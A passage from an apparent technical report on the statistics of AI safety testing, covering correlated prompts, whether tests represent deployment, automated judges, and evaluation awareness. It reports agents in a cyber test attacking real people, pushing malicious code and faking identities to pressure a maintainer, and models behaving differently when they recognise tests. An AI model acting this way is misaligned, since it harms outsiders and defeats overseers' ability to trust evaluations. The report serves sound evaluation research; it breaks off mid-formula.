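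The design effect concerns the variance. To find the probability of a clean result, a reviewer needs a full likelihood model, and the usual choice is the beta-binomial. It gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean p. Within a cluster, the trials are independent at that cluster's rate. The spread of the beta distribution determines r. Setting a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r, the chance that all m trials in a cluster pass is:

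[b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1) / (a + b + m − 1)]

### A clean run of 520 prompts in 52 groups

Suppose a developer's 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, the true failure rate is 1%, and r is 0.1. Then a is 0.09 and b is 8.91, and the formula gives each group a 93.2% chance of passing all ten prompts, compared with 90.4% if the prompts were independent. The chance that all 52 groups pass is each figure raised to the power of 52, or about 2.6% with clustering and 0.5% without it. A system this dangerous is therefore about five times as likely to pass the test as the binomial model implies.

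The table repeats the calculation for several correlations and compares a dangerous rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. The correlations 0.04 and 0.74 are close to those Qiu measured for SWE-bench repositories and GSM-Symbolic templates. Qiu measured correct answers, and harmful answers may cluster differently, so those two rows only indicate a plausible range.

| Correlation within groups | Chance of a clean run at 1% | Chance of a clean run at 0.5% | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is dangerous, from even prior odds |
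|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 11% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 16% | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.74 | 38% | 62% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1 (identical outcomes) | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 43% |

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough estimate of the probability of a clean result. Here the effective sample size is 520/1.9, or about 274 trials, and 0.99 to the power of 274 is 6.4%. The beta-binomial answer is 2.6%, which corresponds to about 363 independent trials. The shortcut overstates the probability in this case, which makes it cautious, because the design effect measures how much the number of failures varies, and much of that variation comes from a few bad groups that fail several times. But a bad group rules out a clean result whether it fails twice or eight times. Kaur calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and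 advises against calculating an exact interval from an effective sample size.

The beta-binomial is itself an assumption, because a mean and a correlation do not fully determine the chance of a clean run. If about 9% of the groups fail 10.9% of the time and the rest never fail, the overall rate is still 1% and r is still 0.1, but the chance of a clean run is 3.4%. If instead one group in a thousand always fails and the others fail 0.9% of the time, the chance is 0.9%. The 2.6% is therefore a reasonable middle value for reviewers to use.

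### What evaluation statisticians recommend

The usual starting point is a paper by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population and recommends clustered standard errors when related questions come in groups. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the mean score. For every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the mean. It then sums these products, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the variance. If questions in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

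Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. A reviewer can't guess the size of the correction from a test's format, since DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage.

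Clustered standard errors have a serious limitation for safety work. In a run with no failures, every score equals the mean, so every term in the formula is zero and so is the calculated error. Such a run gives no information about how failures would cluster, so any value of r has to come from another source.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object more broadly to relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies such error bars for large samples. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each and counted how often each method's interval contained the known true value. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions, intervals based on clustered errors also contained it too rarely on small tests, and only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model reached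 its stated coverage at every size. The simulation favored that method because the data came from the model it assumes, but when they changed how they drew the true success rates, it generally still did at least as well as the standard intervals.

Their Bayesian method can produce an interval from a clean run, but such a run provides little evidence about clustering, so the interval depends heavily on the starting assumption about r. The default assumption puts the median of r at about 0.59, which is far from neutral for a test whose groups are only loosely related.

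Real data support the worry about having few groups. On Qiu's ten-template tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups to estimate the error, raised this to 85%. The bootstrap's coverage was only 53% on programming tests drawn from two repositories, and zero with a single repository, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu got much better results by estimating r from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98% on the tests with fewer sources.

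*HiBayES* (Luettgau and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) jointly models repeated attempts within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. Each group's estimate uses some information from the other groups, which makes it more stable when data are scarce. Their GAIA study covered four models on 165 tasks, with ten attempts per task and 11,650 observations in all. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one, and they recommend the beta-binomial for tests of agents. A later comparison using the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that changing the amount of data shifted the estimated benefit of reasoning a quarter as much under the hierarchical model as under the cluster bootstrap. It also notes that hierarchical models remain rare in AI evaluation.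 At Microsoft, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) take a similar approach in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, modelling scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. "The system refused these 520 prompts" is a claim about benchmark accuracy. A safety case nearly always needs a claim about generalized accuracy. The choice of prompts adds uncertainty to that claim, and shared templates add more.

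Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. According to NIST's *New Report*, an official summary, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. Evaluators can also use them to decide whether to add new questions or repeat existing ones. The systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. Results varied more from question to question on the task about small tables of data, so new questions would help most there. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, the systems were less consistent when given the same question again, so repeats would be more useful.

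### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | On a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | A group label for each trial and many groups | Very little work | Gives an error of zero, so it is no use |
| Hierarchical or beta-binomial model | Group labels, plus a prior or outside data for r | Statistical skill and time to check the fit | Works, but the answer depends on the assumed r |
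| Worst-case correlation (r = 1) | Group labels only | Most of the apparent sample size | Works, and counts each group as one trial |

Clustered errors are a sensible default when a test has many failures and many groups. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates them from a table of individual results. A hierarchical model suits agent tests with few attempts per task. Fitting the model takes very little computing compared with running the tests, but Luettgau and colleagues warn that the analyst must run a series of checks before trusting the output.

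The worst-case method is the easiest to defend but needs the most evidence. For the 520 prompts in 52 groups, it raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to 5.6%, whereas the beta-binomial limit with r = 0.1 is 0.82%. The worst-case method also accounts only for dependence within labelled groups. If one person wrote all 52 templates with the same idea of an attack in mind, the templates may be related too. Salako and Zhao have derived bounds for assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. Dependence between different safeguards needs a separate check.

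For a clean result, a developer could calculate the likelihood ratio three times, with r at 0, at a plausible value and at 1. If the safety case holds at 1, nobody needs to estimate r. If it holds only at 0, the developer has to show that the prompts are independent. If it holds at the plausible value but not at 1, the developer needs evidence for that value, such as results from an older system that failed the same test often enough to show a pattern. Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were enough to plan a programming test for a typical new one. But r varied from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems, so a cautious developer would use a value near the top of that range.

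It takes less effort to avoid dependence between trials when designing the test. At the correlation Qiu measured on GSM-Symbolic, using ten problems per template instead of five reduced the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. The same effort spent on new templates would have reduced it by nearly 30%.

### Signs that a report ignored dependence

None of the nine developer disclosures that Kaur reviewed gave the information about dependence that a reader needs to interpret its harm rates. A reviewer can often spot the omission from the published numbers:

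- The report gives the number of responses but not the number of prompts, or the number of prompts but not the number of templates.
- A score of 0% or 100% has an error bar of zero.
- The reader can reproduce the interval from the total count alone. With failures in 5% of 1,000 responses, the formula for independent trials gives a margin of 1.35 percentage points. If the report prints that margin and the responses came from 100 prompts, the analyst ignored the grouping.
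- The sample size for expert red-teaming is a number of messages or hours, with no count of separate campaigns.
- A success rate over several attempts has an ordinary interval. For success within 16 attempts, even Qiu's corrected intervals contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time on tests with 10 or 20 templates.

If any of these signs appears, the reviewer should ask for a table with one row per response, showing its outcome, prompt, template and campaign. The developer can produce this table without running new tests, and the reviewer can use it to recalculate the result under any of the three methods.

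## Check whether the tests represent deployment

A developer can test a system on 520 independent prompts and still learn little about how it will behave in use, because real users may send different requests. An upper limit from a test applies to the population of inputs the testers sampled. Applying it to deployment requires a linking assumption, a stated relation between the test inputs and the inputs in use.

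Without a reason to think the tests represent deployment, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur shows this by imagining a system whose failures all lie in one region of the possible inputs. Suppose it fails on every request written in Welsh and on nothing else. If one test prompt in a million is in Welsh, the system will almost certainly pass. The test result would be the same however many of its users write in Welsh, and if nearly all of them do, the system will fail nearly all the time.

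### The simplest linking assumption

The simplest linking assumption is that deployment makes no input more than W times as likely as the test did. Let t(x) be the chance that a test trial uses input x, d(x) the chance that a request in deployment does, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on x. Summing over all inputs:

deployment failure rate = Σ d(x) f(x) ≤ Σ W t(x) f(x) = W × test failure rate

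An "input" here means everything the system can see, including its instructions, its tools and the earlier conversation. The system and its safeguards must also be the same in testing and deployment, or f(x) will differ.

With W = 10, the clean run of 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 5.7% on the deployment failure rate, instead of 0.57%. The table gives other values.

| W | Upper limit on the deployment failure rate | Clean trials needed for a limit of 0.57% | Highest chance that a system failing 1% of the time in deployment passes all 520 |
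|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57% | 520 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | about 1,040 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | about 5,200 | 59% |
| 100 | 57% | about 52,000 | 95% |

The likelihood ratio depends on the last column. At W = 10, a system that fails 1% of the time in deployment might fail only 0.1% of the time on the test. Even if the alternative is a system that never fails, the clean run would then lower the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 186 when W is 1.

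Comparing a request type's share of the tests with its share of real usage gives a minimum for W. Suppose that 10 of the 520 test prompts include an uploaded file, but 20% of real requests do. W is then at least about 10. With no failures in the ten file prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for file requests is 26%. Since these are a fifth of the traffic, their failures could make up as much as 5.2% of all requests, which is close to what the W bound gives. Reweighting the results to match real usage does not help when no test has failed, because zero failures remain zero under any weights, so the developer needs to test more file prompts.

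A comparison like this can never show that W is small, since a finer category might reveal a larger ratio. If some real requests are unlike anything the test could have produced, no finite W covers them, but a cautious developer can count them all as failures. If these requests make up a share s of the traffic, the limit becomes W × test failure rate + s. With W = 10 and s = 1%, it is 6.7%.

### Why the operational profile is unstable for AI

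Engineers who test software for reliability try to make W equal to 1 by using an operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a standard account of the method in 1993. The tester lists the operations users carry out, estimates how often each one occurs from logs or from an earlier version of the product, and draws test cases at random in those proportions. If the profile is right, the failure rate in the test directly estimates the failure rate in use.

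The method suits a telephone exchange, where the mix of calls changes slowly and does not depend on the exchange's faults. The mix of requests to an AI system does depend on its faults, because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail and then repeat them. Suppose an attack makes up one request in a million when the developer draws up the profile. If somebody posts it online and it becomes one request in a thousand, W rises to at least 1,000 even though the system has not changed.

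New tools change the operational profile even more abruptly. A system that gains web access starts to receive web pages as input, which tests without web access did not include. Model updates also change what needs testing, because people give a more capable model harder and longer tasks, and the new model may fail on different inputs from the old one. An operational profile for an AI system therefore needs a date, a list of the tools and safeguards it depends on, and a rule for when the developer must measure it again.

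### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations people had with chatbots on public websites in 2023. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by overlap in wording and then by using a neural network to compare meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the user requests was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high.

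On two further measures, which compared whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user requests. A system that passes both has therefore not passed two checks on the same population of real inputs.

The user requests in this comparison came from ordinary use, and attacks should look different. Kaur says the figures cannot show how far the benchmarks are from real attack traffic, and the benchmarks might be close to it. An average similarity also doesn't determine W, because W depends on the most under-represented input.

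Since deployment mixes ordinary requests with attacks, a developer can set a separate limit for each. Suppose that 1% of requests are attacks and that AdvBench represents them perfectly. The clean run then implies that attacks that get harmful answers make up at most about 0.006% of all requests, but it sets no limit for the other 99%. Checking the limit for attacks would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find and considers a more urgent need than bigger benchmarks. Companies with deployed systems have logs of the attacks they caught, but these omit any that nobody noticed.

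### Whether models can recognise a test

The input also includes any cue that reveals a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), an open tool for measuring it, distinguishes between a model's capability to tell tests from deployment and its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. The tool measures only the capability, by asking the model.

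In the best-known measurement of that capability, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. The transcripts therefore contained more clues than the models used.

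These scores also imply a minimum for W. If no input is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the tests, no rule can flag deployment transcripts more than W times as often as test transcripts, so its AUROC is at most 1 − 1/(2W). W must therefore be at least 1/[2(1 − AUROC)]. A score of 0.83 requires a W of at least 2.9, and 0.95 requires at least 10. Those values apply to that benchmark's collections, but a developer could do the same calculation for its own tests and traffic.

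Results on this question go out of date quickly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the models tested could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from real deployment data. In a further round that included the newer models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from deployment data when prompted.

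Other researchers look for the distinction inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that such probes generalised well from simple training data, and concluded that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models and got an AUROC above 0.7 for each model at its best layer. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

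The easiest measurement is to count how often a model writes that it is in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using another model as a judge to make this count in both safety tests and deployment traffic. For Beam, the rates were similar everywhere except in the jailbreak test. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and UK AISI's data support the warning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of alignment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment.

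### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise every test and behave the same, so W can be large without the failure rate changing. Experiments on how recognition affects behaviour have had differing results. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing that reasoning could increase those actions. Tests that have this effect make a system look safer than it is.

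Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than on similar decisions in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

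They also ran an experiment to look for the cause. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate. If that holds more widely, what a model believes a test is about is more useful to know than how often it mentions the test. The comparison assumes that the production decisions matched the test decisions. Still, a reviewer should not assume that evaluation awareness always makes a system look better, and should ask for a measurement of the gap between test and production behaviour, including its direction.

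### Tests built from real usage

Developers can remove many of the cues by building tests from real usage. A tester stops a recorded session just before an important decision and lets the new model continue from there, so everything up to that point is genuine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation, fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits among the company's methods.

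Recorded sessions have limits too, because they come from people using an earlier model with earlier tools and omit attacks that nobody had tried yet. When the new model is an agent and does something that is not in the recording, the tester has to invent the response of the website or program it is using, and the model may notice. In the simulated hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other six models did so in under 10%.

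Before relying on the results, a developer can check for this by comparing how often the model mentions a test in the simulated sessions and in live traffic, as Beam's developers did. The developer can also run *EvalDetectBench*, which works with any test written for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software.

### The July 2026 incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed on July 28, 2026 that data was leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Each agent had to break into the network and find a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, an agent had instead acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

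Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm. This incident is separate from those that Anthropic disclosed from its own security tests the same month.

Nine in 43 is 21%. The exact 95% interval would be 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there.

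The conditions also differed from those of public use. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains, had switched off the cyber safeguards that general-release models carry. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The operational profile changed as models became more capable, and UK AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

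During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether that belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet.

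With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on with the attack in every one of the 25 runs. The attack rate fell only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which brought it down to 3 runs in 25.

### How far test behaviour predicts deployment

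These replays are strong evidence against dismissing a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked whether or not the available information supported that belief, and its stated reasons were often poor. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often simulation awareness appears in the company's internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems right.

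The replays also show how much the form of a test matters. Mythos 5 would mostly have passed a test of direct questions in conditions where it attacked every time. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and did depends on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. A safety case for an agent that carries out long tasks therefore needs tests of long tasks.

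The 21% figure is still not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack people in public use. Setting a minimum rate for deployment requires the reverse linking assumption. If the test made no input more than V times as likely as deployment does, and the system is the same in both, the deployment failure rate is at least the test rate divided by V. Here the systems differed, because public versions have safeguards that the test version lacked. The replays also all started from the same transcript, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. They show that Mythos 5 reliably continued one attack, but not how often it would begin one.

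The 100 simulated exercises cover a wider range of situations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's more recent models did so much less often, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none in 300 runs for Opus 5.5. The 95% upper limit on Opus 5.5's rate is 1% if the runs were independent, or 3% if the three runs of each exercise always give the same result.

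Both limits apply to simulated exercises. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising such tests. When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it found less biased reasoning in its later models, which it suspects is due to changes in its training. Better alignment and better test recognition would both lead to a low failure rate in the exercises, so that rate alone cannot distinguish between them, but a comparison with real agent sessions could.

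Reassuring test results do not always carry over to deployment. Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate configuration error that leaves no permitted solution.

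## Estimate what the tests would miss

Even a test that represents deployment well can report no failures because nobody noticed the ones that happened. The detection probability is the chance that a test, monitor or scorer (the person or program that labels each output) reports a problem that is present. A safety case needs this probability both for the scoring of individual outputs and for the evaluation as a whole. A scorer may label a harmful output as harmless. Even with perfect scoring, an evaluation may fail to expose a dangerous system if the system does nothing harmful during the test.

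### Missed outputs raise the upper limit

Suppose a scorer catches a share s of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. A system that fails at rate p then produces flags at a rate of s × p. A run with no flags sets an upper limit on s × p, so the reviewer has to divide that limit by s to get a limit on p. With no flags in 520 responses, the limit on the flag rate is 0.57%, as before. The limit on the failure rate is 0.72% if the scorer catches 80% of harmful outputs and 2.9% if it catches 20%.

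The likelihood ratio gets weaker as well. The table again compares a dangerous rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5%.

| Share of harmful outputs caught | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of no flags at a 1% rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is dangerous, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.72% | 1.5% | 0.12 | 11% |
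| 50% | 1.1% | 7.4% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 35% | 0.59 | 37% |

With a scorer that catches a fifth of harmful outputs, 520 responses provide about as much evidence as 104 perfectly scored ones.

The estimate of s also has sampling error. If a developer gives the scorer 50 harmful responses and it catches 40, the estimate is 80%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 68%. Using 68% instead of 80% raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.72% to 0.84%, and the two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The 50 examples also have to resemble the harmful outputs that the system under test would produce, which is much harder to check.

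### Correcting for false alarms

Most scorers also flag some harmless outputs. If f is the false-alarm rate, the equation given earlier for the measured attack success rate can be solved for the true failure rate:

failure rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated judges, which are language models that score responses. The method estimates both of the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled, and its confidence interval accounts for the limited number of those responses. In the paper's main example, the judge misses 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so the raw flag rate is too high when the true failure rate is below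 25% and too low when it is above 25%.

For rare harms, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on f, the share of harmless responses the judge wrongly flags. Suppose a judge flags 5% of all responses and catches 60% of harmful ones (s). The corrected failure rate is 6.8% if f is 1%, 3.5% if f is 3%, and zero if f is 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between s and f, so halving the gap quadruples the variance.

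*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to certify that a failure rate is below a chosen threshold. It converts the threshold into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for sampling error in s, f and the measured flag rate. With a threshold of 1%, s at 60% and f at 3%, the equivalent flag rate is 3.57%. The allowance lowers this to about 2.6% when there are 10,000 judged responses and human labels on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. But a system that never fails would still have about 3% of its responses flagged, which is above the 2.6% limit, so it would usually not pass. It would need about 3,400 labelled harmless responses to have an even chance of passing.

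People could instead read 299 randomly chosen responses and, if none was harmful, reach the same 1% limit without a judge. Feng and colleagues prove that their method beats direct human labelling only when the judge is good enough, and they intend it for situations with few human labels and many judged responses. For rare failures, people's time is probably better used checking every flag. That removes the false alarms, so the only correction left is dividing by s.

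A reviewer can use f to spot an incomplete report. If a scorer has a 3% false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags none of 520 harmless responses is about one in 8 million. A developer who reports no flags from such a scorer has either removed flags by hand or used it on responses that were unusually easy to score, and the report should say which.

### How well automated judges detect harm

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated safety judges on Chinese-language responses. They wrote 538 risky requests, produced 8,877 adversarial variants of them and collected answers from four models. Among the answers to the variants, the judges caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. At those detection rates, a clean run of 520, after people had removed any false alarms, would put the upper limit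 on the failure rate between 0.9% and 2.5%.

WildGuard had the fewest false alarms but also the lowest detection rate. PolyGuard flagged 43% of harmful answers and 69% of safe ones, so on this test its flags were slight evidence that an answer was safe. Qwen3Guard can also label an answer "disputed". Counting that label as a flag raised its detection rate from 45% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%, so a safety case that names the judge also needs to state how the developer treated borderline verdicts.

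A judge's detection rate can be much lower for some kinds of case than its average. For two of the 21 kinds of variant, every judge caught less than 27% of the harmful answers, and those two kinds also produced the highest rates of harmful answers. A system that fails mainly in such cases would have a much lower s than the average suggests. The true detection rates may be lower still, because models supplied most of the reference labels. Where three stronger models agreed on a label, people checked only a fifth of the cases. If those models miss the same harmful answers as the judges, the test counts some of those misses as correct.

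*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead uses 6,642 human labels of responses that four open-weight models gave under attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy over all responses would be higher, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge can score correctly. For the same reason, the set gives no estimate of how many harmful responses the first judge missed. The judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it appears. On responses that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%.

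Judges also differ in which kind of mistake they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar had up to twenty misses for every false alarm, and adding examples to its instructions reduced this to about five. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from scoring a disproportionate number of the bad responses. A developer who leaves these responses out of the count will overstate the detection rate.

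*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found six LLM judges more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The results also show why raw agreement is a poor measure. On the regulated topics, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across six languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Nearly all its verdicts were the same, so most would have matched by chance. Similarly, if 1% of outputs are harmful, a scorer that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time but detects none of the harmful ones.

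All of these tests used single answers. Long agent tasks may be harder to score, because a fault can depend on what happened many steps earlier. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions for real customers, argues that developers should use the judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality score, rather than just report the two together. When a task leaves a checkable result, such as a changed database, a developer can compare it with the intended result instead of relying on a judge. This comparison shows whether the task went wrong but doesn't identify the step where it did.

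### From single outputs to a whole evaluation

A perfect scorer is no help if the evaluation never provokes the dangerous behaviour. Let q1 be the chance that an evaluation raises an alarm on a dangerous system, and q0 the chance that it raises one on an acceptable system. An "alarm" is whatever result the developer has agreed to treat as a warning. For one evaluation:

likelihood ratio if there is no alarm = (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

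likelihood ratio if there is an alarm = q1 / q0

For n independent repeats with no alarm, the combined ratio is the first ratio to the power n. The benchmark is a special case with 520 prompts, a scorer that catches 20% of harmful outputs, and an alarm if the scorer flags at least one output. Here q1 is 65% for a system with a 1% failure rate and q0 is 41% for one with a 0.5% rate, so the first formula gives 0.59, as in the table above.

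| q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio, no alarm | Likelihood ratio, alarm | Chance that the system is dangerous after no alarm, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 34% |

In Kaur's red-team example, a test with a 90% detection rate provides no evidence if its false alarm rate, q0, is also 90%. Kaur calculates that even with q0 at 85%, five clean runs provide less evidence than one clean run with q0 at 10%. The fourth evaluation misses half of all dangerous systems, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety, but an alarm is strong evidence of danger because false alarms are rare.

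Since q0 cannot be negative, the likelihood ratio after no alarm is at least 1 − q1. A developer who wants a single evaluation without an alarm to cut the odds of danger tenfold must therefore show that the evaluation would catch at least 90% of dangerous systems, whatever q0 is.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, made an early attempt to model this. They put dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and give the set of tests a sensitivity, r, at each level. The evaluation's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can fall short of the system's true level but never exceed it. The chance of missing a system that has crossed a threshold is:

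e^(−A), where A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level

If A is 1, the tests miss 37% of such crossings, and if A is 3, they miss 5%. In this model, a system below the threshold never sets off a test above it, so q0 is zero and e^(−A) is also the likelihood ratio of a result below the threshold. A gap in the tests just above a threshold makes a missed crossing likely, because A stays near zero until the system is well past the threshold. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is usually hard to quantify accurately. Researchers have since tried to measure detection directly by building systems with known problems.

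### A limit that more tests cannot lower

Repeating an evaluation lowers the likelihood ratio only if each repeat gives a dangerous model a new chance to fail. Evaluation awareness can remove that chance. Let a be the probability that a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well throughout. Its probability of passing every test is then at least a, however many tests the developer runs. An acceptable model's probability of passing them all is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below a. If a is 0.5, a reviewer who starts at even odds cannot get the probability of danger below one third.

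With p1 and p0 as the two failure rates when the model does not recognise the tests, the full formula for n clean trials is:

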